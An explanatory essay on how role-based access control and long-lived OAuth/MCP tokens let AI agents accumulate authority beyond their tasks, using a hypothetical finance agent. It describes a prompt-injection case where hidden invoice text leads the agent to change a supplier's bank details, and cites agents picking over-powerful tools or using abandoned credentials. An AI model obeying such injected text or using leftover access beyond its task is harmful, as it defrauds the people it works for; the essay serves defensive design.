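# Long-lived tokens and accumulated access in AI agents under role-based access control

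## What do roles, tokens and capabilities mean for an AI agent?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. It can read a mailbox, query a database, edit a file or place an order, and a service has to decide whether to allow each action. Access control is the part of computer security that deals with these decisions. Most of its methods are older than language models. Roles date back to the multi-user computers of the 1970s, and the tokens that programs present to web services follow standards from 2012. Organisations have often applied these methods to agents unchanged, giving an agent a role and a long-lived token much as they would give a new employee a job title and a door pass. But an agent changes task many times a day, and the access it received for a finished task can stay usable long afterwards.

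A hypothetical finance agent at a mid-sized company reads invoices on Monday, emails suppliers on Tuesday, changes one supplier's bank details on Wednesday, and releases a payment on Thursday. For each task, the finance manager approves a new token, a piece of data that the agent presents to a service to show what it may do. Each token is valid for 90 days.

### Roles

Role-based access control (RBAC) attaches permissions to roles and assigns those roles to people. A permission is the right to perform one kind of operation on one resource or class of resources, such as reading invoices or editing supplier records. The simplest model in *Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) has four parts: users, roles, permissions and sessions. A role is a job function, such as accounts clerk. A session is a period of work in which a user activates some or all of their assigned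 roles. A user can have many roles and a role can have many users. The same is true of roles and permissions.

What a user can do at a given moment depends on the session. If PA is the set of all pairs (p, r) in which role r carries permission p, then

permissions(s) = the union, over every role r active in session s, of { p : (p, r) ∈ PA }

A session's permissions are the union of the permissions of its active roles. Suppose a company gives its finance agent two roles. "Supplier clerk" lets it email suppliers and change their bank details, and "payments clerk" lets it read invoices and release payments. With both roles active, the agent has all four permissions, so it can change a supplier's account number and then pay money into that account. Neither role allows this on its own, and taking the union doesn't account for whether anyone intended the combination.

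Fuller versions of RBAC add such a term by hand. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) describes a rule called static separation of duty, which specifies a set of roles and a number n, and forbids any user to hold n or more roles from the set. In the paper's example, one role in a company requests expenditure and another approves it, so nobody may hold both. For the finance agent, the set would be {supplier clerk, payments clerk}, with n = 2. The rule prevents only conflicts that somebody foresaw and wrote down. The basic model in the same proposal, however, requires that users be able to exercise the permissions of several roles at once. Ferraiolo and colleagues admitted that this requirement was arguably too strong, sensible for an organisation with hundreds or thousands of roles but perhaps not for one with tens. NIST, the US standards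 institute, lists INCITS 359-2012 as the current standard.

Sessions also let a careful user limit the damage from mistakes by activating a powerful role only when a job calls for it. The basic model leaves this choice entirely to the user, and by "user" Sandhu and colleagues meant a human being. They noted that the idea could extend to "intelligent autonomous agents such as robots" but left these out for simplicity. That simplification fits badly when the user is a language model.

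### Tokens

A role describes what someone may do. A program also needs a credential to present when it requests access, and for web services that is usually a token issued under OAuth 2.0. Before OAuth, a person who wanted a program to fetch their data from another service commonly gave it their password. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, notes that the program then had to store the password and got far more access than it needed. The owner could not limit how long the access lasted, or revoke one program's access without revoking it for all of them.

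OAuth grants access through a separate authorization server. In Hardt's example, a woman wants a printing service to fetch her pictures from a photo-sharing site. She signs in to the authorization server, which the photo site trusts, and approves the request there, so the printing service never receives her password. The authorization server then issues an access token to the printing service, which presents it to the photo site. The photo site checks the token and releases the pictures.

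An access token is a string of characters. It can be a reference that the receiving service looks up, or it can contain the information itself, digitally signed. *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Bertocci) standardised the signed form. Besides the issuer's name and a unique identifier, such a token has these main fields, shown with values that the finance agent's Wednesday token might hold.

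| Field | Meaning | Wednesday's token |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The person whose access the token represents, or the program itself if no person is involved | The finance manager |
| Client | The program that holds and uses the token | The finance agent |
| Audience | The service that should accept the token | The supplier database |
| Scope | The operations and resources the token covers | Edit supplier bank details |
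| Issued at | Start of the token's life | Wednesday, 9 a.m. |
| Expiry | End of the token's life | 90 days later |

A token's optional fields can list the subject's roles, which is one way to combine tokens with RBAC. The supplier database checks the token's signature, audience and expiry time, and can do so without contacting the authorization server.

No field in the table names the task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) says the same of OAuth scopes in general. A scope such as "files.read" does not encode the purpose of the access, the relevant documents, or an expiry tied to the task's completion. The finance agent's token has only an expiry date built in. Bertocci's format requires that date but lets the issuer choose it, and the specification's sample token lasts about 245 days. The sample only illustrates the format,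 but it does not encourage short lifetimes.

A token's lifetime matters because OAuth servers typically issue bearer tokens, which anyone holding a copy can use. Jones and Hardt (2012) define bearer tokens by this property in a companion specification with the same main title, *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*. The holder does not have to prove possession of a secret key, so a thief with a copy can do everything the rightful holder can. Jones and Hardt therefore recommend that servers issue bearer tokens lasting one hour or less, particularly to programs running where information may leak, and that each token specify the services it is for. The finance agent's tokens last 90 days, which is 2,160 times the recommended maximum.

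Refresh tokens let a program that works all day get new access tokens when its one-hour token expires. The program sends its refresh token only to the authorization server, never to the service that has the data. The authorization server returns a new access token with the same scope or a narrower one, and no person has to approve access again. An agent with a one-hour access token and a refresh token can therefore keep its access for as long as the refresh token lasts, so the access token's lifetime reveals little about how long the agent will have access. The sample server response in Jones and Hardt's specification states a lifetime of 3,600 seconds for the access token but doesn't state one for the refresh token. *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration* (Watson, 2026), a draft standard, proposes response fields that would give the missing expiration dates.

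API keys are older and give less control. A service generates a long secret string for an account and lets in any program that sends it, so the service can't distinguish the agent that should have the key from an intruder who copied it. Surapani and colleagues describe such keys as coarse in scope, since a key usually opens a whole account or service endpoint, and say that they are revoked manually and irregularly. Revoking a permission means cancelling it before it expires, and a static key may have no expiry time.

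### Capabilities

Most writing about AI uses "capabilities" to mean a model's skills, such as writing code or planning a trip. In access control, a capability is a permission held in usable form, most commonly a valid token. This second meaning is the one that matters for accumulated access. By this definition, a simple script with an administrator's key has more capabilities than a highly skilled model with no tokens.

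That sense has a strict version and a loose one. The strict version comes from operating-system research of the 1960s. Each running computation had a list of capabilities. Every entry pointed to one object, such as a segment of memory, and recorded whether the computation could read, write or execute it. The program used an entry by giving its position in the list, and the operating system handled the rest. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a capability as "an unforgeable ticket" that counts as proof that the presenter may access the object named in it.

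Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, stress that in a capability system one reference can both identify a resource and carry the permission to use it. In the more common arrangement, a program names a file, and the system separately checks whether that program may open it. Someone without access to the file can then give its name to a program that has access, and get that program to misuse its permission. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem. Miller and colleagues also complain that people had used the word "capability" for several different security models, so confusion about the term predates AI agents.

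Writers on agent security now use "capability token" for many credentials that are not capabilities in the strict sense. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, give the name to a signed data structure that identifies the agent, the party granting access, the target resource and the limits on its use, including an expiry date. Their design does keep something of the older idea, because an agent that passes access on to another agent can only narrow it. But the token is text, which software can copy, and its force comes from the checks that a service runs on the signature and the identities. No operating system holds it out of the program's reach. (Subramanian and Sengupta try to make up for this with a separate "wallet" program that keeps credentials away from the language model.)

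The finance agent's Wednesday token is further from being a strict capability, because its scope covers the bank details of every supplier and the agent names the supplier in each request. A strict capability would point to one supplier's record, and an agent holding only that capability would have no way to address any other record.

### How an agent gets its access

Companies usually give an agent access in one of four ways. The crudest is to let it use the user's login. The agent works in a browser or on a desktop where the user has already signed in, or it has the user's password, and it can do whatever the user can do. All of Hardt's objections to password sharing apply.

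A company can instead create a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. OAuth supports this through the client-credentials grant, in which the program proves its own identity and receives access that somebody arranged beforehand. Service accounts suit software whose behaviour doesn't change. Surapani and colleagues point out that a conventional service account runs a stable program against predefined resources, whereas an agent chooses its tools as it works.

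With a delegated OAuth token, a particular person approves the access, and the token can identify both that person and the agent. The finance agent gets its four tokens this way. Of the arrangements, this one makes it easiest to trace later who delegated which access to which agent.

A developer may also put an API key in a settings file or environment variable on the machine where the agent runs. Any program that can read that file or variable can use the key too. Surapani and colleagues connect this habit with "shadow agents", which an organisation has never registered and does not govern. The service being called may receive only a generic key that doesn't identify whose agent is calling.

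### Tools, injected instructions and least privilege

The model doesn't need to see any of these credentials. A host program shows it descriptions of the available tools, and the model replies with a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. The host carries out the request and returns the result, which can influence the model's next step. The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is a widely used standard for connecting AI agents to tools and data services in this way. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share designed to take actions. They also cite earlier research that found that MCP servers, the programs that offer the tools, often have broad access to the machines they run on.

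The results that come back to the agent are a weak point because they can contain a prompt injection, which is text placed in material an agent reads that the model then follows as an instruction. Suppose an invoice arrives the following Monday with an instruction in tiny white type to update the supplier's account number because it has moved banks. If the model follows it, it calls the supplier database with Wednesday's token. The database accepts the change because the token is genuine, in date and broad enough in scope. Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a way around authorization, in which the agent acts on untrusted text with the authority of the person who set the task. They conclude that a system should treat the model's output as one input to an access decision, never as the decision itself.

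Under least privilege, one of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles, a program should have only the permissions its current work requires. This limits what such a line of text can make an agent do. An agent that could only read invoices might still be fooled by the white text, but it couldn't act on it. RBAC can support the principle, as Sandhu and colleagues note, but cannot enforce it, because an administrator can give a role too many permissions. The finance agent violates the principle by Tuesday morning, because its job is then to email suppliers but it can still read every invoice. By Thursday it has four tokens that will all be valid at once for 87 days.

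## Why do roles designed for people fit AI agents badly?

RBAC works tolerably well for an accounts clerk, who does roughly the same job from month to month, logs in under one name, goes home in the evening and eventually leaves the company. Each of these habits helps keep the clerk's access secure. Some are requirements in the formal models and the rest are unstated assumptions, but nearly all of them fail to hold when an agent has the clerk's role.

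### A stable job at a human pace

Sandhu and colleagues justified roles partly by their stability. People move in and out of a role, but an organisation's functions change less often, so an administrator can define a role's permissions once and then mostly assign people to it. They cited a study of 28 organisations which found that a role's permissions changed more slowly than its membership.

An agent's needs change with every task. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, give the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a service where programmers store their projects in repositories. With one common kind of token, the assistant can use about 40 tools in every repository its user can reach, and 16 of those tools can write. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs two read-only tools. A token limited to those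 two would be safer, but the next task is to fix a failing build, which means writing code, and the one after that may involve another repository. A single role that covers all this work has to include whatever any of the tasks might need, so it is too wide for almost every one of them. (Researchers have begun to measure how much too wide.)

An agent's job can also change without anyone editing its role. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent that was approved to read a calendar and later gains email or payment tools. They recommend fresh approval whenever someone adds a tool or changes how one works.

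No RBAC model sets a maximum number of actions per hour, and there was little need for one when the users were people. Thomas and Sandhu (1997), in *Task-based Authorization Controls (TBAC)*, sum up ordinary access control in one rule, which is that if the user has the permission, the system allows the action. The system doesn't count uses, so a permission can be used any number of times. A clerk who misunderstands an instruction might spoil a dozen supplier records before a colleague notices, but an agent that takes two seconds per record could spoil 1,800 in an hour, much too fast for a quarterly access review to prevent the damage. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 article by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, also warns about the speed and scale of agents, and says they may try several routes to a goal and use tools or data that nobody expected.

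Sessions are meant to limit what a user can do at one time, and in Sandhu and colleagues' model a session ends when the user ends it. Some systems also close idle sessions, which the model treats as optional. But an agent has no reason to log out, and an idle timer never runs out if work keeps arriving. A token can also outlast the session. The finance agent's Wednesday token works for 90 days whether or not a session is open. This leaves the agent with residual authority, meaning permission it can still use after the task that justified it has ended.

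### Leaving, identity and judgement

When a clerk resigns, the personnel department knows the date and can have the account closed, but nobody is notified when an agent no longer needs access to a supplier's bank details. Surapani and colleagues consider revocation harder for agents than for departing staff because many more events should trigger it, including a finished task, a cancelled workflow, a removed tool, a new prompt or model, a leaked credential and an unusual pattern of calls. They propose four states for an agent's identity (registered, active, suspended and retired), so that an organisation can shut an agent off without deleting the records an investigator would need.

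Sandhu and colleagues explicitly require a one-to-one match between user identifiers and human beings in RBAC, and warn that limits on combining roles break down if one person has two identifiers. Agents can break this match by holding several identifiers or by sharing one with a person. An agent with a service account, a borrowed login and two API keys looks like several users. If an agent works through the finance manager's login, no one can tell from the payment log whether the agent or the manager released the money.

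People commonly hand their own credentials to agents, according to Fisher and Galluzzo, who want every agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper published for comment, leaves open whether the details attached to an agent's identity should be fixed or change with the task.

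Finally, RBAC lets users decide when to activate a powerful role, so it relies on them to understand what their access is for. Language models are poor at limiting themselves to the access they need. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios where a less powerful tool would have been enough. Six agents chose a more powerful tool in over 30% of cases.

An employee also has personal reasons to be careful. Some earlier access-control schemes gave each user a budget for risky actions and expected people to use it slowly, since heavy use could bring an audit. Parkinson and colleagues point out that an agent does not fear an audit, so the system has to enforce the budget itself. Surapani and colleagues accept that training makes models propose fewer unauthorised actions, but it cannot guarantee that any particular action will be authorised. Clerks also show poor judgement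 at times and can be fooled by a forged invoice, but an agent can also be misled by instructions in white type that a clerk would not see.

### Separation of duty

Static separation of duty forbids a user from holding conflicting roles, to stop one person from completing a fraud alone. Dynamic separation of duty lets a user hold both roles but not have both active at the same time.

Suppose the finance agent's company applies the static rule to its supplier clerk and payments clerk roles, but wants one agent to do both jobs. The rule blocks the assignment, but an administrator can get around it by creating a "finance assistant" role with all four permissions. The rule covers only the two original roles, and the agent now has neither. Sandhu and colleagues described a similar problem in role hierarchies, where a project supervisor inherits the permissions of both programmer and test engineer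 even if the company has declared those roles incompatible. They thought this might be acceptable in some cases but not others, and left the choice to the organisation.

The administrator could instead create two service accounts, one for each role. This satisfies the rule, but the same model, with the same memory, controls both accounts.

An agent can collect permissions that the company deliberately keeps separate even if everyone follows the rule. For example, a supplier clerk might approve the agent's Wednesday token and a payments clerk Thursday's. Each clerk has only one role, and each token correctly names its approver, but the agent now holds both permissions.

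A dynamic rule, which forbids having both roles active at once, does no better. On Wednesday the agent activates the supplier role, changes an account number and deactivates the role. On Thursday it activates the payments role and sends the money. The two roles are never active together, so the rule allows this. A dishonest employee with both roles could do the same, so the weakness is old, but an agent can switch roles between tool calls. Long-lived tokens add a newer weakness, because the Wednesday token still works after the agent deactivates the supplier role, unless the supplier database looks up the agent's current roles at each request. The agent can therefore have working tokens for both roles on Thursday, even though only the payments role is active.

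According to Parkinson and colleagues, information also stays in a model's context after the agent loses permission to read it, and ordinary dynamic separation of duty does not account for this. Their design permanently marks a session for each sensitive kind of access it has had. In a simulated attack, an agent reads private code, loses that access, and then asks to submit a change to a public repository. The system refuses because the session has already handled private data. The same rule would block a legitimate task that moves private code into a public project, so the owner would have to approve an exception.

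All these failures involve a sequence of steps, and Sandhu and colleagues said in 1996 that controlling sequences was outside the scope of RBAC. They expected other controls, built on top of roles, to manage sequences such as the stages a purchase request goes through before it becomes an order.

### People collect permissions too

Employees also keep access they no longer need, a problem known as privilege creep. Someone who moves from payments to purchasing keeps the payments role for the handover, and then nobody removes it. Excess access rarely stops anyone from working, so few people complain. Fisher and Galluzzo include privilege creep among the reasons over-broad access has persisted for decades.

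The best-known figure is from Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, which drew on more than 500 risk assessments of companies' cloud systems and found that identities (the accounts of people and programs) used only 1% of their permissions. More than 60% of identities had used none in the previous 90 days. Microsoft's *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* found that more than 90% of identities used less than 5% of their permissions. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* covered 209 million identities and put the share of permissions used at 2%.

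These numbers are weaker evidence about people than they look. In the 2023 data, programs outnumbered people ten to one, so about 91% of the identities were things like virtual machines, apps and scripts. A low percentage also doesn't show that permissions built up over time. More than half of the identities were "super admins" with access to everything, and an account like that has many unused permissions from its first day. Microsoft also sells a product that finds and removes unused permissions. The reports do show that excess access was widespread well before most companies had agents, but not how quickly people acquire it.

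People and agents both accumulate access because somebody grants it for a good reason and nobody takes it back. An employee who changes jobs every two years has held five jobs after a decade, while a busy agent may finish five tasks in a morning, so the agent's access can grow much faster.

Excess permissions pose almost a different kind of risk in agents than in people. Parkinson and colleagues observe that excess authority persists because the people who have it never use most of it. A clerk's forgotten payments role usually does no harm until the clerk turns dishonest or a thief takes over the account. An agent reads emails, invoices and web pages from strangers all day, and a prompt injection in any of them can make it use an old permission, even if no one has stolen its credentials. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that even an agent with narrow access may come across abandoned credentials and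 use them to get more. Companies' decades of living with privilege creep among their staff are therefore poor evidence that they can live with it in agents.

### Remedies from 1997 and 2001

Thomas and Sandhu warned in 1997 that without active management, permissions "will probably remain 'on' long after the workflow tasks have terminated". To prevent this, an administrator would have to track every task by hand, which they called impossible. They proposed task-based authorization controls, which tie each permission to a step in a task and let the software switch it on and off.

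They modelled the idea on signing a paper form. A signature permits certain actions for a limited time, and only certain people may give it. The electronic version, an authorization-step, records who may approve the step, who actually did, which permissions the approval turns on, and how many times each one may be used. In set notation, ordinary access control and the task-based version compare as follows:

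ordinary: P ⊆ S × O × A

task-based: P ⊆ S × O × A × U × AS

P is the set of permissions, S the users or programs, O the objects and A the actions. The task-based version adds U, the limits on use and validity, and AS, the authorization-steps. An ordinary permission might let the finance agent edit supplier bank details. A task-based permission would let it edit one supplier's bank details once, under the approval given for Wednesday's task.

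An authorization-step starts dormant. When a task invokes it and the approval succeeds, it becomes valid and its permissions turn on. Each use reduces the number of uses left, and after the last one the step becomes invalid and the system deletes it. An administrator can put a step on hold, which suspends its permissions without cancelling them. Each step keeps its own permissions, whereas an RBAC session pools the permissions of all its active roles. The system records who carried out each step, so it can stop whoever changed a supplier's bank details from releasing the payment in the same workflow. With this rule, the finance company could catch the Wednesday-to-Thursday fraud if it recognised that both steps belonged to one workflow and that the same agent carried them out.

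*TRBAC* (Bertino, Bonatti and Ferrari, 2001) enables and disables roles on a schedule. For example, a company can enable the part-time staff role only on working days from 9 a.m. to 1 p.m. Triggers link roles. In the paper's hospital example, the night nurse's role is enabled whenever the night doctor's is, and the trainee nurse's role is enabled two hours after the day nurse's, because the day nurse is too busy at first to supervise. A security officer can override the schedule in an emergency. If orders to enable and disable a role conflict and have equal priority, the role is disabled. Bertino and colleagues built a working version on a commercial database, and their definition of a user already included "an autonomous agent". Joshi, Bertino and colleagues later extended the model with limits on duration.

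A timetable would help the finance agent. If the supplier role were available only on Wednesdays, it would be off when the following Monday's invoice arrived with the hidden instruction, although the supplier database would again have to check the role as well as the token. But a timetable doesn't turn the role off when the task is finished, so if the agent completes its one bank change at 9.05, the role stays on for the rest of the day.

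Task-based authorization ties permissions to the task, but someone has to describe that task first. Thomas and Sandhu had in mind office procedures with known steps, such as sales orders and bank transfers. They mentioned "agent-based distributed computing" as an application, meaning the conventional software agents of the 1990s. A language model, however, generates its steps as it works. Their paper is also conceptual and has no test results, since the prototype was still being built.

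### Why organisations settled for roles

Roles are easier to manage than individual permissions. Bertino and colleagues explain that when an employee changes jobs, the security officer withdraws one role and grants another instead of going through every permission. According to Sandhu and colleagues, assigning people to roles also takes less technical skill than deciding which permissions each role should include, so a company can leave the assignments to less specialised staff.

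Roles also help managers see who can do what. Kuhn, Coyne and Weil (2010), in *Adding Attributes to Role Based Access Control*, considered this critical for organisations that need to know how much risk their employees' access creates. They acknowledged the common complaints that roles are hard to set up and inflexible where work changes quickly. Roles that account for details such as the time of day are more precise, but a large organisation may need thousands of them, a problem known as role explosion.

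Roles were a reasonable compromise for human staff. Their duties changed slowly enough for an administrator to keep their access roughly up to date, and most of their excess permissions went unused. Task-based control would have required a company to describe its procedures in detail and connect them to every system that enforces access. When an AI agent changes task several times a day, roles save much less work but still match permissions to tasks imprecisely.

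### Can roles be made to work?

Companies could use RBAC better than they do. In Sandhu and colleagues' model, a session can add and drop roles as it runs, so the program that hosts the finance agent could activate the payments role for a payment task and drop it afterwards. This would be a real improvement, especially if the host program, rather than the language model, chose when to activate the role. But during the task, the agent would still have the role's permissions for every supplier and invoice, and the change would not affect tokens already issued.

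Attribute-based access control (ABAC) can supply the detail that roles lack. It decides each request by applying rules to facts about the user, the action, the resource and the circumstances. The finance company could write a rule that lets the agent change bank details only for the supplier named in its current task, and only during that task. But Kuhn and colleagues noted that ABAC may need up to 2ⁿ rules for n attributes, so ten yes-or-no attributes could require 1,024 rules. NIST describes the approach as easy to set up but complex to manage.

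A harder problem with agents is where the facts come from. A clock can supply the time and a database the supplier's name, but the purpose of a request may exist only in the model's own account of what it is doing. Surapani and colleagues conclude that without a trustworthy component to supply the purpose, the system will either refuse too many requests or rely on information from the model it is supposed to control. If the white text on an invoice has misled the finance agent, the agent may sincerely report that it is updating a supplier's records.

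Fisher and Galluzzo argue that companies should build on what exists and fix old bad habits before looking for new solutions. They attribute most of the trouble with agents to these habits, such as shared passwords, permanent keys and over-broad access. Standards already allow tokens that are short-lived, narrow in scope and tied to one service. An OAuth extension called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession makes a stolen token much less useful, because the sender must also prove that it has a secret key. Another, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a program request more precise permissions than a broad scope. Fisher and Galluzzo caution against asking a person to approve every step, since people who see too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading. They also accept that the standards will have to evolve and that modern protocols don't automatically fix over-broad access.

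Surapani and colleagues, writing in September 2026, are less confident in the inherited models and write that "no classical model maps cleanly onto these agents". Roles are too coarse for judging a single action. Rules based on relationships, such as who owns a document, can't detect whether a series of permitted steps has drifted from its purpose. A capability for a whole email service still allows too much. They find the same gap in the agent platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which can restrict the kinds of tool or service an agent may use but do not record which user's task justifies a particular call. Their review covers 89 sources chosen from about 180 and is not meant to be exhaustive. They assessed each model by analysis and did not test the models on working agents.

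The two positions are closer than they sound. A company that follows Fisher and Galluzzo will know which agent made a request and who is responsible for it, and finer controls would be of little use without that knowledge. But the company still won't know whether the request belongs to the agent's current task. Surapani and colleagues would also keep roles, but only for broad limits. They would use attributes to judge each call in context and pass narrower capabilities to any helper agents. They expect the main difficulty to be combining these methods without making the rules impossible to understand or the checks too slow.

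## How does an agent's authority grow when tokens outlive tasks?

An agent's authority at any moment is everything its live grants allow. A grant is one act of giving access, such as issuing a token or approving a command, and it stays live until it expires or somebody revokes it. If P(g) is the set of permissions in grant g, then the agent's authority at time t is

A(t) = the union of P(g), over every grant g that is live at time t

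A new grant enlarges this set or leaves it unchanged. The set shrinks only when a grant expires or somebody revokes it, and only if no other live grant covers the same permission. The formula does not depend on whether a task has ended. If N(t) is the set of permissions the current task needs, the agent's excess authority is A(t) minus N(t). Part of the excess is residual authority from finished tasks, and the rest comes from grants that were too broad from the start, such as the finance agent's Wednesday token, which covers every supplier although the task concerned only one.

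Researchers who study coding agents, which write and run software, use similar definitions. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts with an agent that has no grants from earlier tasks and defines its state after h tasks as the set of grants that have neither expired nor been revoked. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) defines an agent's usable authority as its initial permissions plus those from live grants, limited to what current policy allows. Each permission in this model specifies a tool, a type of access, a resource and an effect, along with the task's intent and current phase.

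In Santos-Grueiro's main example, a coding agent has to carry a timeout setting from one file into another, and needs to edit the second file only until the tests pass. If it can still edit that file afterwards, it has what Santos-Grueiro calls lingering authority. The file's name may well stay in the conversation, but that is harmless on its own if the agent can no longer open the file.

### Unexpired tokens and refresh tokens

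The simplest way for an agent to accumulate authority is to keep a token after completing the task it was issued for. If the finance agent finishes Monday's invoices in an hour, its 90-day token is valid for another 2,159 hours.

Ordinary tokens for Slack, the workplace chat service, do not expire, according to its developer guide *Installing via OAuth authorization code flow*. They stop working if the workspace owner uninstalls the program, the user removes it, or the person who first approved it has their account closed. The program can also revoke its own token, and developers can choose expiring tokens instead. By default, though, an agent that summarised one channel in January can still read that channel in December.

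Refresh tokens have a similar effect even when access tokens are short-lived, so the formula should use the refresh token's expiry. According to Google's developer documentation, a project still in testing usually gets refresh tokens that last seven days, and administrators of Google Cloud organisations can make users log in again after 1 to 24 hours. Google also allows at most 100 refresh tokens per user account for each program, and creating another cancels the oldest without warning. These limits depend on elapsed time or the number of tokens, so a refresh token can outlast its task by months or stop working partway through it.

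The current MCP specification, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), lets a client (the part of the host program that talks to an MCP server) request a refresh token by adding the "offline_access" scope. The authorization server decides whether to issue one. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, explains that refresh tokens are particularly useful for agents because their work may continue long after the user's first interaction. According to the Model Context Protocol proposal behind this guidance, however, clients describe themselves when they register, so a malicious one could claim to support refresh tokens to get long-lived access.

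A renewed token also doesn't show that the user is still present. WorkOS's *MCP* (2026), an article from a company that sells login software, describes an agent that calls a tool to delete a production database. The call goes ahead because the user granted the necessary scope three hours earlier. WorkOS adds that an agent's connection can last for days after the user's original login, and that MCP has no standard way for a server to require a fresh login before a dangerous action. A server can respond to a missing scope, but requesting more scope wouldn't solve the problem of an absent user.

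### Scope requests that only grow

A program that asks at the start for every permission it might need will usually get too many. Incremental authorization is meant to avoid this by letting a program request each scope when it first needs it. For instance, an app might ask for access to a user's calendar only when the user opens the calendar feature. *OAuth 2.0 Incremental Authorization* (Denniss, 2020), a draft standard based on Google's practice, proposes that programs request scopes one at a time but keep a single grant containing all of them, so that developers don't have to manage a separate token for each feature.

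Denniss described two ways to merge the grants. A program that can keep a secret, such as one on a company's server, adds the setting "include_granted_scopes" to its request, and the authorization server includes the scopes the user granted earlier. A program that can't keep a secret, such as a phone app, sends its existing refresh token when it collects the new tokens. The authorization server checks that the refresh token is still valid and belongs to the same user and program. The new tokens then cover both the old and new scopes, unless the server grants less.

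The draft expired in November 2020, but developers didn't need it to merge grants. According to slides for a meeting of the IETF, the body that maintains OAuth, many had already done so because OAuth did nothing to stop them. Google's *How to handle granular permissions* turns on the "include_granted_scopes" setting in its sample code and calls it best practice. Slack merges scopes automatically. If a user approves reading channels and later approves writing files, the resulting token covers both, and removing either scope requires revoking the whole token.

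For an ordinary app, this is better than asking for everything at the start. An app has a fixed list of features, and someone who connects a calendar probably wants it to stay connected. An agent has no such list, and a user who approves access for one task has given little sign of wanting it to last. The merged grant treats both approvals the same way.

MCP's version is the step-up flow, which starts when an agent's token is too narrow for a request. The server should refuse with an error listing the scopes that the operation needs. The client then takes these steps:

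1. It reads the scopes in the refusal.
2. It computes the union of those scopes and the ones it has requested before.
3. It asks the authorization server for a new token with the combined set.
4. It retries the original request, a few times at most.

After a refusal, the client requests all the scopes it last requested, plus those listed in the refusal. Suppose the finance company replaces its separate tokens with one MCP server that offers all four finance tools. The agent connects on Monday with permission to read invoices, and the server refuses its first request on each of the next three days.

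| Day | Scope in the refusal | Scopes in the client's next request |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | Email suppliers | Read invoices, email suppliers |
| Wednesday | Change bank details | Read invoices, email suppliers, change bank details |
| Thursday | Release payments | Read invoices, email suppliers, change bank details, release payments |

Each refusal lists one scope, and each day's task needs only that scope. But each day's request lists more scopes than the last, and if the finance manager approves them all, Thursday's token covers the whole week's tasks. The flow also doesn't revoke the earlier tokens, so they work until they expire.

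### Why MCP clients keep their old scopes

The union rule fixed a fault that appeared when WunderGraph, a software company, gave each of its MCP tools a separate scope. In *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, Soormally describes connecting a sample client from MCP's official software kit to a server with two tools. One listed employees and needed the scope "employees:read", and the other updated an employee's mood and needed "employees:write".

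The client started with the read scope and listed the employees. When it tried to update a mood, the server refused and required the write scope. The client got a new token, but its code had replaced the read scope with the write scope, so the token could write but not read. The next request that needed the read scope failed, and the client swapped the scopes back, which left it unable to write. The approval window kept opening in the browser.

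To prevent this, the specification at the time called for servers to include the client's existing scopes in each refusal, so that the client could request whatever the refusal listed. Soormally objected that a refusal should describe what the operation needs, as the underlying OAuth standard requires, and that a server would otherwise have to keep track of what each client already had. Soormally proposed that clients combine the scopes themselves. The specification of 28 July 2026 adopted this rule, which Descope, another company that sells login software, traces to proposal SEP-2350.

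The union rule stops the loop, but it keeps much more access than that requires. The client in Soormally's test needed both scopes during one task. It could have combined them for that task and dropped them at the end, or kept two tokens and chosen between them for each tool, an arrangement Denniss had listed as an alternative for ordinary apps. A client that never drops a scope is easier to program because it doesn't need to detect when a task ends.

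The Model Context Protocol specification advises clients to request only the scopes they need and to start with a small set, but neither the current step-up flow nor the guidance on refresh tokens includes a step for dropping scopes when a task ends. The specification also recommends keeping earlier scopes, so the set requested by a client that follows its recommendations will only grow. Because keeping them is not strictly required, a developer could add a step that drops them.

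The user and the authorization server can each still refuse a request, however. Denniss noted that a user may turn down an additional scope for any reason, and that a successful response may grant less than the program requested, or even less than it had before. An authorization server can also narrow a token's scope when it renews the token. Denniss would have let servers reject a request as "overbroad" if it covered more than one feature reasonably needs. Under this test, an authorization server might have rejected the finance agent's request on Thursday for all four scopes.

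The MCP wording makes refusals less lasting than they should be. In one passage, the client adds new scopes to those it previously *requested*, so a scope that the finance manager refused on Tuesday can reappear in Wednesday's request, bundled with one the agent needs. Another passage refers to scopes previously *granted*, which would exclude the refused one, and a developer could reasonably follow either passage.

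Agents may also request additional scopes less often in practice than the specification suggests. In *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope*, a bug report on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, gurudatta-stripe (2026) complained that the tool did not offer the step-up flow. The person who replied had trouble finding any MCP server that used scopes this way, because all the ones they knew granted the full permissions of the user's account. This is one person's experience, but an agent on such a server cannot accumulate scopes, because it starts with all of them.

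### Ways to drop a scope

In *Grant Management for OAuth 2.0*, Lodderstedt, Low and Postnikov (2023) drafted an OAuth extension that lets a program manage its grants explicitly, including by shrinking them. According to Authlete's *Grant Management for OAuth 2.0*, a program can choose "merge", which adds new permissions to a grant, or "replace", which swaps the accumulated permissions for new ones. SIX's *Grant Management*, the rulebook for a financial-data platform, makes both operations mandatory for service providers and requires "replace" when a scope or account must be removed. With "replace", the finance agent could request only the payments scope on Thursday and drop the other three.

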